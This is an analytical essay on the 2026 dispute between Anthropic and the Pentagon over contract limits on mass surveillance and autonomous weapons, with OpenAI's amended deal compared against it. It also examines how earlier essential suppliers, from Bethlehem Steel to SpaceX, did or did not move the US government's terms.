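Yet on 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, posted that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a copy of the post on Finviz, a stock-market site. If both sides meant what they said, they agreed that the military should do neither, but disagreed about whether a supplier's contract should prevent the military from doing so later.

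They also disagreed about what the law already forbids. Amodei told Michael that "all lawful uses" was not enough because American law permits some domestic surveillance. For example, government agencies can often buy location records from data brokers. A few records reveal little, but a model that combines millions of them could reconstruct where a person lives, worships and sleeps.

The last big gap may have been over a clause on the bulk acquisition and analysis of data. In a memo to his staff, reported by the cryptocurrency site Coinlive, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon proposed removing the clause towards the end of the talks. If he was right, the Pentagon was rejecting the part of the surveillance restriction that added most to existing law. But this is one side's account, written just after the talks had collapsed.

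### "Very close"

On the evening of 27 February, Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) described an impasse over the two exceptions and said that neither the Pentagon nor the White House had contacted the company about the talks. The talks resumed within days. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designations, Michael thanked Amodei for a quick new draft and apparently attached revised language. He wrote that, after reviewing the draft with his lawyers, he thought the two sides were "very close", and that he was running out of time.

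This is the best evidence that the refusal had changed the Pentagon's position at all. If Hegseth's clause had been the only acceptable answer, Michael would have had little reason to keep drafting. But we can't tell from "very close" which side had conceded, and Anthropic's quick new draft might have contained a large concession.

Michael may also have been close to agreeing to a text that Hegseth would have rejected. A source familiar with Hegseth's thinking told Axios that there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic accepted any lawful use. People at Anthropic, also unnamed, believed they had been very close to a deal. Both accounts could be accurate if the first describes Hegseth's position and the second describes talks with Michael.

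The talks seem to have ended almost immediately. On 5 March, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported that Amodei was negotiating again, and Michael posted the same day that no negotiation was active. In between, a memo had leaked in which Amodei called some of the Pentagon's and OpenAI's public statements "straight up lies" and said the administration disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump. He apologised for the memo soon afterwards. The timing suggests that the leak hurt the talks, but no one has shown that the two sides would otherwise have signed a deal.

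In the August podcast, Michael said Anthropic pulled out on the Thursday before the deadline while calling Trump a dictator. The documents don't support this. Anthropic said publicly that Thursday that it was not walking away, and the dictator remark sounds like a loose paraphrase of the memo, which came later. Michael's account is useful evidence of how the Pentagon saw the dispute, but it is less reliable on the order of events.

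### What OpenAI got

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agreed to the "any lawful use" language within hours of the breakdown. OpenAI soon published parts of its contract and, after heavy criticism, announced amendments in early March. The table compares the amended terms, as OpenAI described them, with Anthropic's position.

| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's amended agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
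| General rule | All lawful uses except two | All lawful purposes |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare with current models | No directing of autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon | Use allowed, subject to the two restrictions | No use without a further contract change |
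| If the law changes | Restrictions stay the same | Laws and policies as they stood at signing |
| Technical control | None once the model is installed | Cloud hosting, OpenAI's own filters and cleared OpenAI staff |

OpenAI got much less than Anthropic wanted on autonomous weapons. Pentagon policy permits such weapons but requires testing, senior review and appropriate human judgment over the use of force, so OpenAI's clause also allows a weapon that passes the review. The clause would add a restriction only if the Pentagon later loosened its policy, because OpenAI reads the contract as holding the Pentagon to the earlier version.

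The amended surveillance clause is stronger. Buying personal data is often lawful, so a promise not to use purchased data to monitor Americans restricts the government more than the law does. According to Amodei, the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to give way on this same subject. But the clause applies only to intentional surveillance, and it opens by referring to applicable law, which a government lawyer could use to argue that the clause adds nothing to existing law.

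The exclusion of intelligence agencies also goes further than the law requires and further than anything Anthropic had asked for. But the two sides can agree to change it, and an agency that wants the model will presumably ask for that change.

Amodei dismissed OpenAI's technical safeguards as "safety theater". According to RoboRhythms' *Amodei's Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, he argued that a model can't reliably detect whether a human is supervising it or whether the data it receives comes from Americans. This is a good objection to relying on filters alone, but it is less effective as a defence of Anthropic's own terms, which Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing.

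### Did Anthropic's refusal help OpenAI?

OpenAI says the limits were its own. It might have got them even without Anthropic's refusal, since the Pentagon was already negotiating with OpenAI before Anthropic's deadline.

Still, Anthropic's departure improved OpenAI's bargaining position. In the running example, suppose the second developer can offer the state a gain of at most 30. While the first developer is offering 40, the second has no lead and can't insist on any restriction. If the first leaves and nobody else is available, the second can keep any restriction that reduces the state's gain by less than 30. A third developer offering 20 would cut that limit to 10. The Pentagon had a third developer, xAI, whose Grok it had just cleared, but on 27 February it also needed to show that a leading company would accept its rule.

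Anthropic's refusal probably had more influence on the amendments to OpenAI's deal. OpenAI had already signed the deal and made the changes because critics, many of whom compared the company with Anthropic, thought the first version was too weak. The Pentagon could have refused to reopen the agreement, but it had just publicly lost one leading developer, and conceding a qualified promise about a use it said it didn't want was less damaging than a second dispute.

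These limits do not seem to have become the standard. According to the blog RoboRhythms, the agreements the Pentagon announced on 1 May use the same "all lawful purposes" wording that Anthropic had refused. The Pentagon has not confirmed this. Sam Altman had asked the Pentagon to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI company, and if it had done so without reservation, Anthropic would at least have been offered a compromise. It is doubtful that Anthropic would have signed, since those terms still left the Pentagon to interpret the law.

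### Better models and divided officials

Anthropic gained new leverage from its next model. On 7 April, the company announced Project Glasswing, which uses its Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in software. This was less than six weeks after the president told every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had briefed senior officials before the announcement and later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" discussions with senior White House officials. According to news reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were deploying Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to use it.

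The first injunction had suspended the president's order by then, so agencies were free to buy from Anthropic again. The injunction doesn't explain why they wanted to use Mythos.

Suppose an agency looks for software flaws, so the two restrictions cost it nothing. At a price of 60, it gains 40 from the first developer's model and 30 from the second's, so a ban on the first developer costs it 10. If the first developer's new model is worth 130, the agency gains 70 from it and the ban costs it 40. Suppose also that accepting the developer's restrictions in the main military contract would cost the state 34. Conceding to get the new model would leave the state 6 better off, while exempting the agency from the ban would leave the state 40 better off because it would keep its rule everywhere else.

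The government did roughly this when it exempted the NSA's use of Mythos. Anthropic could have prevented it by refusing to supply Mythos until the Pentagon changed its terms, but it committed substantial resources to secure critical software for national security customers for free. Withholding a defensive tool would have looked terrible and helped the government argue that Anthropic was an unreliable supplier. The better model therefore brought Anthropic access and goodwill but did not change the clause.

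Relations worsened again in June, around the time of the export controls on two new Anthropic models. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), officials complained that the company had failed to "honor" an executive order on cybersecurity, and sources blamed poor communication between Anthropic and the White House. Neither complaint was about autonomous weapons or surveillance.

By September, parts of the administration were publicly contradicting each other. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" and added that the company had done what the administration asked. A day later, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defence industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Curi also reports that Anthropic had been giving its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing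 with the White House. A week later, Michael dismissed a widely shared warning about AI from an Anthropic researcher (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*).

When Lutnick praised Anthropic, he said the company had done what officials asked. This suggests that Anthropic, rather than the government, gave way, at least on the matters his department cared about.

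The state is better treated here as several bargainers. The officials who most wanted Anthropic's models could not change Hegseth's clause, and Hegseth could not stop civilian agencies from buying. Robert Putnam analysed a similar problem in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). A negotiator who needs approval at home can credibly demand more because fewer deals will pass, but the risk that none will pass is also greater. Michael needed Hegseth's approval, and Amodei had to consider his staff and customers, so fewer deals were acceptable to everyone than the emails suggest.

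Division within the government can help a supplier sell without helping it keep its terms. By October, Anthropic had an expanded discount agreement for civilian agencies, but its designation at the Pentagon had been upheld.

No settlement was public by early December 2026. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still listed the Washington case as ongoing in mid-November. The government's appeal in the California case had been on hold at both sides' request while they waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule. In March, Axios had suggested a compromise in which Anthropic would accept some wording on lawful use and perhaps donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children. Brad Gerstner, an investor in Anthropic who had helped design the scheme, could have mediated. Nothing suggests that either side pursued the idea.

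### Why there was no deal

The usual explanations are that Anthropic's lead was too small, that it refused in public, that the people involved disliked each other, that both sides were defending a principle, and that the government wanted to deter other suppliers. They partly explain different things: the failure to agree by the deadline, the severity of the punishment, and the collapse of the March talks.

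Claude's small lead explains why the Pentagon could eventually do without it, but does not explain the deadline very well. Michael said that in February the department was "single-threaded on this one vendor" and that he needed time to bring in others, which was a reason to delay the confrontation. If the department had no interest in the two forbidden uses, even a lead of a few months should have made the restrictions worth accepting.

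Disagreement over the principle of who decides explains the February breakdown better than each side's interest in one contract does. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, despite a threatened loss that its executives estimated in the billions. The Pentagon rejected limits on things it said it didn't want to do.

The principle also had a practical side, because the Pentagon was negotiating with several suppliers. Suppose the state loses only 2 by writing the two limits into Anthropic's contract, but then loses another 4 for each of eight other suppliers that get a similar limit. Its total loss is 2 + 32 = 34. A developer with a lead of 50 could still keep the limits, while one with a lead of 30 could not. In this case, a small lead and the principle both give the state a reason to reject the limits, and the evidence can't fully separate their effects.

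OpenAI's amendments count somewhat against this explanation. If every limit set a dangerous precedent, the Pentagon should have refused OpenAI's as well. It may have accepted them because they came under an "all lawful purposes" clause, which let it grant them without admitting that a supplier may forbid a lawful use. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that military contract records show close ties with all four major developers, including Anthropic, so a general reluctance to work with the military is not a plausible explanation.

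The Pentagon could have let the contract go without punishing Anthropic, so the punishment needs a separate explanation. Judge Lin found no mention of a supply-chain risk in the record until the dispute had become public. The government then announced the measures the day after Amodei's public refusal. This timing and the complaints about the press in Michael's memorandum are strong evidence that publicity made the punishment worse. But Hegseth had threatened the supply-chain risk designation on 24 February, two days before the refusal, so Amodei's statement cannot have been the original cause. The cause may have been earlier press coverage, or an essay and an interview in which Amodei discussed AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

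The D.C. Circuit disagreed with Lin about what caused the designation. In an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the judges called the refusal itself the "impetus." The government likewise told Lin that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had said nothing in public. That claim is hard to reconcile with the government's continued negotiations in March with a company it had just described as an unacceptable threat.

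Deterrence fits that conduct better. Lin thought the Pentagon might well have made a quiet deal once it had punished Anthropic publicly. Other suppliers would have seen the punishment and perhaps never learned the terms of the deal. The evidence for this motive is indirect, since no official has said on record that the measures were meant to frighten OpenAI or Google. The best evidence is how far the measures reached beyond military systems.

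Personal hostility is well documented on both sides, and it may have mattered most in March. Michael had publicly called Amodei a liar with a "God-complex", and Amodei's memo was about as harsh. Someone involved could plausibly have refused to sign after reading the memo. Almost everyone else in the talks told Axios that there would have been a deal without Hegseth and Amodei. But those people had an interest in blaming the two men, and Michael wrote his most hopeful email after his worst insults. Lin also described the private negotiations as consistently respectful.

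Dellinger points to another possible motive: Michael held shares in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. The shares gave him a conflict of interest, but he kept trying to reach a deal in March, which makes it less likely that they were the main reason for the breakdown.

The later months offer some evidence that the quarrel was not mainly about Amodei's manner. Brown took over more of the relationship with the White House, the Commerce Secretary declared his trust, and civilian agencies signed up for cheaper access, but the Pentagon's position did not change. If Amodei's manner had been the main problem, a new representative and a better model should have softened the Pentagon's position too. The evidence is only partial because Hegseth and Michael were still the officials in charge.

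## When have other essential suppliers moved a government's terms?

The US government depended on reluctant suppliers many times before it depended on Anthropic. Three of the earlier cases were about price and involved a shipbuilder in the First World War, the maker of an anthrax drug in 2001, and a maker of aircraft parts in the 2010s. In four more recent cases, Google, Apple, SpaceX and Microsoft refused to help or threatened to withdraw a service, though Microsoft's customer was Israel.

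### A shipbuilder in wartime

In 1917 German submarines were sinking so many ships that the United States needed as many new ones as it could get. The Emergency Fleet Corporation, a government company, asked Bethlehem, the largest shipbuilder in the world, for a lump-sum price and a guaranteed delivery date for each ship. Bethlehem refused both and proposed that the government pay the actual cost, a fixed fee, and half of any savings below an estimate agreed in advance.

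Much of the profit therefore depended on the estimate. For a given actual cost, every $100,000 added to the estimate earned Bethlehem another $50,000. The company's vice-president, Joseph Powell, testified that he had added $10 a ton to his own expert's figures, mostly because he expected the government to bargain him down. On a typical tanker contract, the government negotiated the estimate down by less than 6%. Across thirteen contracts, the estimates exceeded actual costs by almost 29%, and Bethlehem, which had not risked a loss, claimed a profit of about $24 million, or 22% of cost.

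The government went to court to avoid paying the full amount, arguing that Bethlehem Steel had forced it to agree. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *United States v. Bethlehem Steel* (1942). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the Fleet Corporation could have ordered the ships at a price set by the president, or taken over the shipyards. No one had mentioned a takeover to Bethlehem. The company had also offered in writing to accept whatever terms the Fleet Corporation's general manager thought right, and its ships cost the government less than comparable ones from other builders.

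Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, calling the power to seize the shipyards "an empty weapon". The government needed people who knew how to build ships, and it could not seize their willingness to work quickly. Bethlehem admitted that the government's main need was for its organisation. Frankfurter also pointed out that the government's negotiators had never been told of the company's generous written offer. When they recommended the contracts, they wrote that the prices were unsatisfactory but that the nation needed the ships.

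In *The Government at the Mercy of Its Contractors*, Parrillo (2005) agrees with Frankfurter on the practical question, concluding that the state had the legal power to seize defence plants but not the means. That seems right for a programme in which speed mattered so much, because a seized yard that took a year to get going would have been a poor alternative to an expensive contract. The majority's evidence is still a reason not to attribute the whole 22% to the emergency, since some of it may have come from Bethlehem being good at its job.

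In April 1942, two months after the ruling, Congress gave the government another remedy by passing the Renegotiation Act, which let it recover excessive profits on war contracts. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in *Lichter v. United States* (1948). The law came far too late to help with Bethlehem's ships, but later suppliers could not assume that they would keep the price they had negotiated.

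### The price of Cipro

In October 2001, someone mailed anthrax to journalists and members of Congress. Cipro, made by the German company Bayer, was then the only antibiotic that American regulators had approved for inhaled anthrax, and Bayer's patent ran until 2003. The US government wanted a large stockpile of the drug.

Bayer's lead was smaller than this suggests. Barr Laboratories, a generic drug maker, said that with a large order it could be producing 30 to 40 million tablets a month within six weeks (Bradsher and Andrews, 2001, *Administration Announces Deal to Purchase Cipro at Discounted Price*). It could sell them for less than $1 each if it didn't have to pay Bayer royalties. Other antibiotics also worked against the strains in the attacks, and the existing reserve could treat about two million people. So a patent granted by the government was most of what kept Bayer's competitors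 out.

American law already let the government use a patented invention without the owner's consent. The Congressional Research Service's *Innovation and Intellectual Property Issues in Homeland Security* explains that the owner can sue for reasonable compensation but can't get a court to stop the use. Yet the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, at first said that breaking Bayer's patent would be illegal. But on 23 October he told a House subcommittee that he would not accept Bayer's price and was ready to ask Congress for authority to force generic production, according to *HHS: Cipro price too high* (Burnell, 2001). The two sides announced a deal the next day.

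| Price per tablet | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Bayer's usual wholesale price to pharmacies | $4.67 |
| Earlier discounted federal price | $1.77 |
| Bayer's offer on 23 October | $1.75 to $1.83 |
| Canada's price for one million tablets | $1.30 |
| Agreed US price for the first 100 million | $0.95 |
| Agreed US price for optional second and third orders | $0.85 and $0.75 |

The first order cost $95 million, according to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2001). It would have cost $177 million at the earlier federal price.

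Accounts differ on whether a patent threat caused the discount, and *Who's Afraid of Section 1498?* (Morten and Duan, 2020) sets out three. Most reporters and scholars concluded that Thompson had threatened to override the patent and that this forced Bayer to give way. Alex Azar, then the department's general counsel, said Thompson never threatened to break the patent and had only told Bayer he was willing to ask Congress for authority to buy generics. Helge Wehmeier, who ran Bayer's American business, said the talks had taken less than ten minutes and involved no threat.

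Wehmeier's version is hard to believe, because Bradsher and Andrews reported that he arrived expecting a short visit and stayed into the evening. Azar's distinction makes little difference to the bargaining, because a company that hears a minister offer to ask Congress for permission to buy from its competitors can infer that the government could do so if it refuses. Bayer later told investors that the American and Canadian governments had considered compulsory licensing of the drug.

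The size of the order probably mattered too. Canada overrode the patent and ordered a generic version, yet it then paid Bayer $1.30 a tablet, more than the United States, which had only talked about an override but ordered a hundred times as much. The American price was just below the $1 that Barr had mentioned, which is roughly what the outside-option principle predicts when a buyer has a credible alternative. The match may be partly luck, since the government would also have owed Bayer an unknown amount of compensation for using the patent.

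Bayer could easily afford the concession. KFF Health News' *HHS to Buy Cipro at Two Different Prices* reports that three generic makers said they could sell the drug for about 40 cents, and the head of another company estimated Bayer's production cost at no more than 20 cents. These figures came from competitors, but even if each tablet cost Bayer 40 cents to make, the company would have made 55 cents on it at the discounted price of 95 cents. The pills were for an emergency stockpile, so the discount didn't lower what pharmacies paid. Overriding Bayer's patent would have been much worse for the company, because other countries might have done the same.

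An override was risky for the government too, because it was resisting demands from poorer countries for wider rights to override patents on AIDS drugs. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthrax Cases Reshape Drug Price Debate* reported that negotiators for those countries were encouraged by Thompson's stance. This risk may explain why Thompson at first ruled out an override, although the government had routinely relied on the same power in its purchases for decades.

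### Parts that only one company makes

TransDigm, an American company, buys firms that are the only makers of particular aircraft parts. Several firms usually compete to supply a part while an aircraft is being designed. The winner often becomes the only source of spares for an aircraft that may fly for another 25 to 30 years. Williamson described this change from many bidders to a bilateral monopoly, but TransDigm can buy the winner's position after the competition is over.

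The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Business Model for TransDigm Group Inc* (2021) examined 153 Pentagon contracts for 107 parts from 2017 to mid-2019 and calculated that TransDigm had earned at least $20.8 million in excess profit on 150 of them. The contracts totaled $38.3 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *DEFENSE BRIEFING* (2022), so the Pentagon paid more than twice what the auditors thought reasonable.

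TransDigm objected that the audit had found no wrongdoing and had made its margins look larger by measuring profit against cost instead of revenue, according to BloombergQuint's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits*. The second objection is partly fair, because a part that costs $100 and sells for $200 earns a profit of 100% of cost but only 50% of revenue. However, the choice of measure doesn't change how much the Pentagon paid.

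TransDigm could usually withhold its cost figures because most of its orders were small. Suppliers had to certify their costs only on contracts above a threshold, which Congress raised from $750,000 to $2 million in 2018, and more than 95% of the Pentagon's contracts with TransDigm fell below it. Contracting officers could ask for cost figures on smaller purchases but couldn't insist. They requested figures for 26 parts and received them for two. When the auditors asked at Congress's request, TransDigm provided data for 152 of the 153 contracts.

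The excess profit averaged about $139,000 per contract. A second manufacturer would have to copy the part, test it and get it approved for a military aircraft, which could easily cost more than that. So the Pentagon had little reason to seek another source for any one part, although the overcharges added up. TransDigm also had little to fear from losing the business. According to its *Direct US DoD Sales*, direct sales to the Pentagon made up about 6.5% of its revenue between 2019 and 2023, and small orders of the kind the auditors criticised made up 1.3%.

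Publicity led TransDigm to return money once. A 2019 audit found $16.1 million in excess profit on earlier contracts. At a congressional hearing that year, Representative Ro Khanna denounced "war profiteers" who "hold us hostage", as quoted in Defense News' *Pentagon watchdog US should insist TransDigm refund 20 million in excess profit* (2021). TransDigm refunded the $16.1 million, about 0.3% of its annual revenue. After the second audit, the Pentagon sent 31 letters asking for refunds. BNN Bloomberg's *Pentagon contractor accused of overcharges is pursued by lawmakers* reported that the department had received no refunds and could not compel one. Pentagon officials had also drafted a change in the law to make suppliers hand over cost data, but Congress left it out of the 2021 defence bill.

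### Google and Microsoft withdraw

Google's work on Project Maven began as software to help analysts find objects in drone footage. The initial contract was reportedly worth $9 million to $15 million, or about 0.01% of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company. Thousands of employees signed a letter demanding that Google leave the project, and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June 2018 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract after it expired the following March. A week later Google published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

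The Pentagon didn't change Maven to keep Google. It had most of a year to find replacements, and other contractors took over the work. Maven grew into the system that the military was using with Claude in 2026. Google eventually changed its position, dropping its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 and agreeing the following year to supply models for classified systems. Leaving in 2018 solved Google's problem with its staff but had little effect on what the military could do.

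In August 2025 *The Guardian*, *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the company had checked its own business records, not the customer's data.

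Microsoft could do this because the recordings were on its computers. Anthropic could not have switched off a model installed on the Pentagon's networks. Israel also had no obvious way to order an American company to keep a data centre in the Netherlands available to it. But *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved the data out in early August, within days of the first articles, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. An Israeli security official told reporters that Microsoft's decision would not harm operational capabilities. Officials would probably say that in any case, but the unit had seven weeks' warning, which makes the claim quite plausible.

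### Apple and the locked iPhone

Apple refused to help the FBI unlock an iPhone, in a dispute that did not involve a sale to the FBI. In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, and the FBI recovered an iPhone one of them had used. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it imposed growing delays between attempts. On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove these protections. The FBI could then have tried all 10,000 possible four-digit passcodes.

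Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, refused in a public letter, arguing that such a tool would endanger every iPhone owner. The government said it wanted help with one phone. The Justice Department relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, a general law that lets courts issue the orders they need to do their work. Apple contested the order, and on 29 February a judge in New York ruled in a separate case that the law didn't give the government this power.

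The higher courts never settled the question. On 21 March, the day before the hearing, the Justice Department told the court that an outside party had shown the FBI a possible way to unlock the phone. A week later the department reported that it had the data and no longer needed Apple's help. Senator Dianne Feinstein later said the FBI had paid $900,000.

The FBI had misjudged its own alternatives. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general reported that the head of one FBI technical unit had known a vendor who was about 90% of the way to a solution. That official learned only shortly before the government went to court that colleagues needed help. For weeks, Apple's cooperation had seemed indispensable to the officials demanding it, although a better search within the FBI might have found the alternative. Apple continued to refuse, and the FBI got into the phone without its help.

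### SpaceX and the Dragon threat

SpaceX had the strongest technical position of the seven companies. On 5 June 2025, during a public quarrel over a budget bill, President Trump suggested cancelling Elon Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would begin decommissioning its Dragon spacecraft immediately. Dragon was the only American spacecraft then regularly carrying astronauts to the International Space Station. Boeing's Starliner had malfunctioned on its first crewed flight the year before, which left Russia's Soyuz as the only alternative.

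Musk withdrew the threat within hours, after a stranger on his social network advised him to cool off. Carrying it out would have hurt SpaceX considerably, because NASA provided about 7% of its revenue and the company needed government licences for its launches. Stephen Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, was already calling for the government to seize SpaceX under the Defense Production Act.

The government didn't carry out its threat either. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cancel. So SpaceX's lead protected its existing business, but the quarrel also gave the government a reason to reduce that lead. *The Washington Post* reported that NASA and Pentagon officials had urged competitors to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster, much as the Pentagon later recruited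 alternatives to Claude.

### The seven cases side by side

| Case | Supplier's lead | Time pressure on the state | Supplier's dependence on the state | State's power to compel | Who moved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bethlehem, 1917–18 | Large | Very high | High during the war | Strong in law, weak in practice | Mostly the state |
| Bayer, 2001 | Small without the patent | High, eased by a stockpile | Probably low | Strong and usable | Bayer |
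| TransDigm, 2015–19 | Large for each part | Varied by part | Low | Weak | Mostly the state, with one refund |
| Apple, 2016 | Smaller than the FBI thought | Moderate | Negligible | Disputed in court | The state dropped its demand after finding another way |
| Google, 2018 | Small | Low | Negligible | Not used | Google left and later returned |
| SpaceX, 2025 | Very large | High if flights had stopped | Moderate | Possible but not used | Both dropped their threats |
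| Microsoft, 2025 | Small | Low | Negligible | Very weak | Microsoft withdrew and the unit moved its data |

Suppliers that depended little on the state could easily refuse its terms, but that didn't make the state give way. Google and Microsoft could lose the government's business and give up almost nothing, and their government customers could manage without them. Bethlehem depended heavily on government orders, since the war programme needed all its yards at full capacity. It still got most of what it asked for, because the state needed the ships at least as badly as Bethlehem needed the orders.

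The power to compel mattered most when the state could get what it needed without the supplier's help. Another company could make Bayer's tablets, so overriding the patent would have produced the drug. Taking over Bethlehem's yards would not have produced the ships in time. For the same reason, compulsion is more likely to get a state a frontier developer's finished model than its next one.

### Do suppliers win more often on price?

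Two of the three suppliers in the price cases kept most of what they wanted. None of the four in the other cases got a government to accept a new limit and remain a customer under it. Google and Microsoft did stop their own involvement, and Apple never had to write the software, which is a success for a company that only wants to avoid taking part. There is no public evidence that any of the three stopped the activity itself.

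One likely reason is that a government that pays too much still gets what it wanted to buy. Bethlehem's overpriced ships could carry troops as well as cheaper ones. An official who needs the ships can sign the contract, complain about the price and let taxpayers pay it, but one who accepts a limit on use gives up part of the purpose of the purchase and may later have to explain why a company was allowed to set that limit.

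A government can also get around a supplier's refusal over use more easily than a dispute over price, because the replacement only has to be good at the task the supplier forbids. The FBI's vendor made Apple's refusal irrelevant because it could open one model of iPhone, though it could not have made iPhones and so would have given the FBI no leverage over their price.

Overcharging can also go unnoticed for years. Auditors reconstructed TransDigm's profits only after the Pentagon had paid, and the courts did not finish dealing with Bethlehem's profits until 1942. Bayer, however, had to defend its price while the anthrax letters were front-page news and members of Congress were comparing it with generic prices, and it gave way. Suppliers' refusals over how their products are used often become public early because employees or journalists start them, so other suppliers can see if the government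 concedes.

But the difference may have less to do with price and use than with how replaceable the companies were. Bethlehem, TransDigm and SpaceX were very hard to replace, unlike Google and Microsoft, but Musk wasn't asking to limit what NASA could do with Dragon. None of the seven cases shows a supplier with a large lead insisting on a restriction while it kept selling to the state. Anthropic came closer than any of them, but it lost its Pentagon work while keeping its restrictions.

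The way these disputes became known also biases the list towards suppliers that won on price. Auditors and government lawyers pursue prices that look too high, so a list like this one leaves out suppliers that charged a fair price or gave a discount when an official objected. Seven well-known cases spread over a century can't provide a success rate. They also involve different relationships, since the FBI was demanding help from a company it wasn't buying from, and Israel was dealing with a foreign company.

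Quiet agreements about use are even harder to count. A company may drop a restriction after one phone call, or a ministry may sign a supplier's standard terms because it has no plans for the forbidden use, and neither has any reason to announce it. The Pentagon worked under Anthropic's two restrictions for two years before the dispute. If it had never asked to remove them, few outsiders would have known that it had accepted a supplier's limits.
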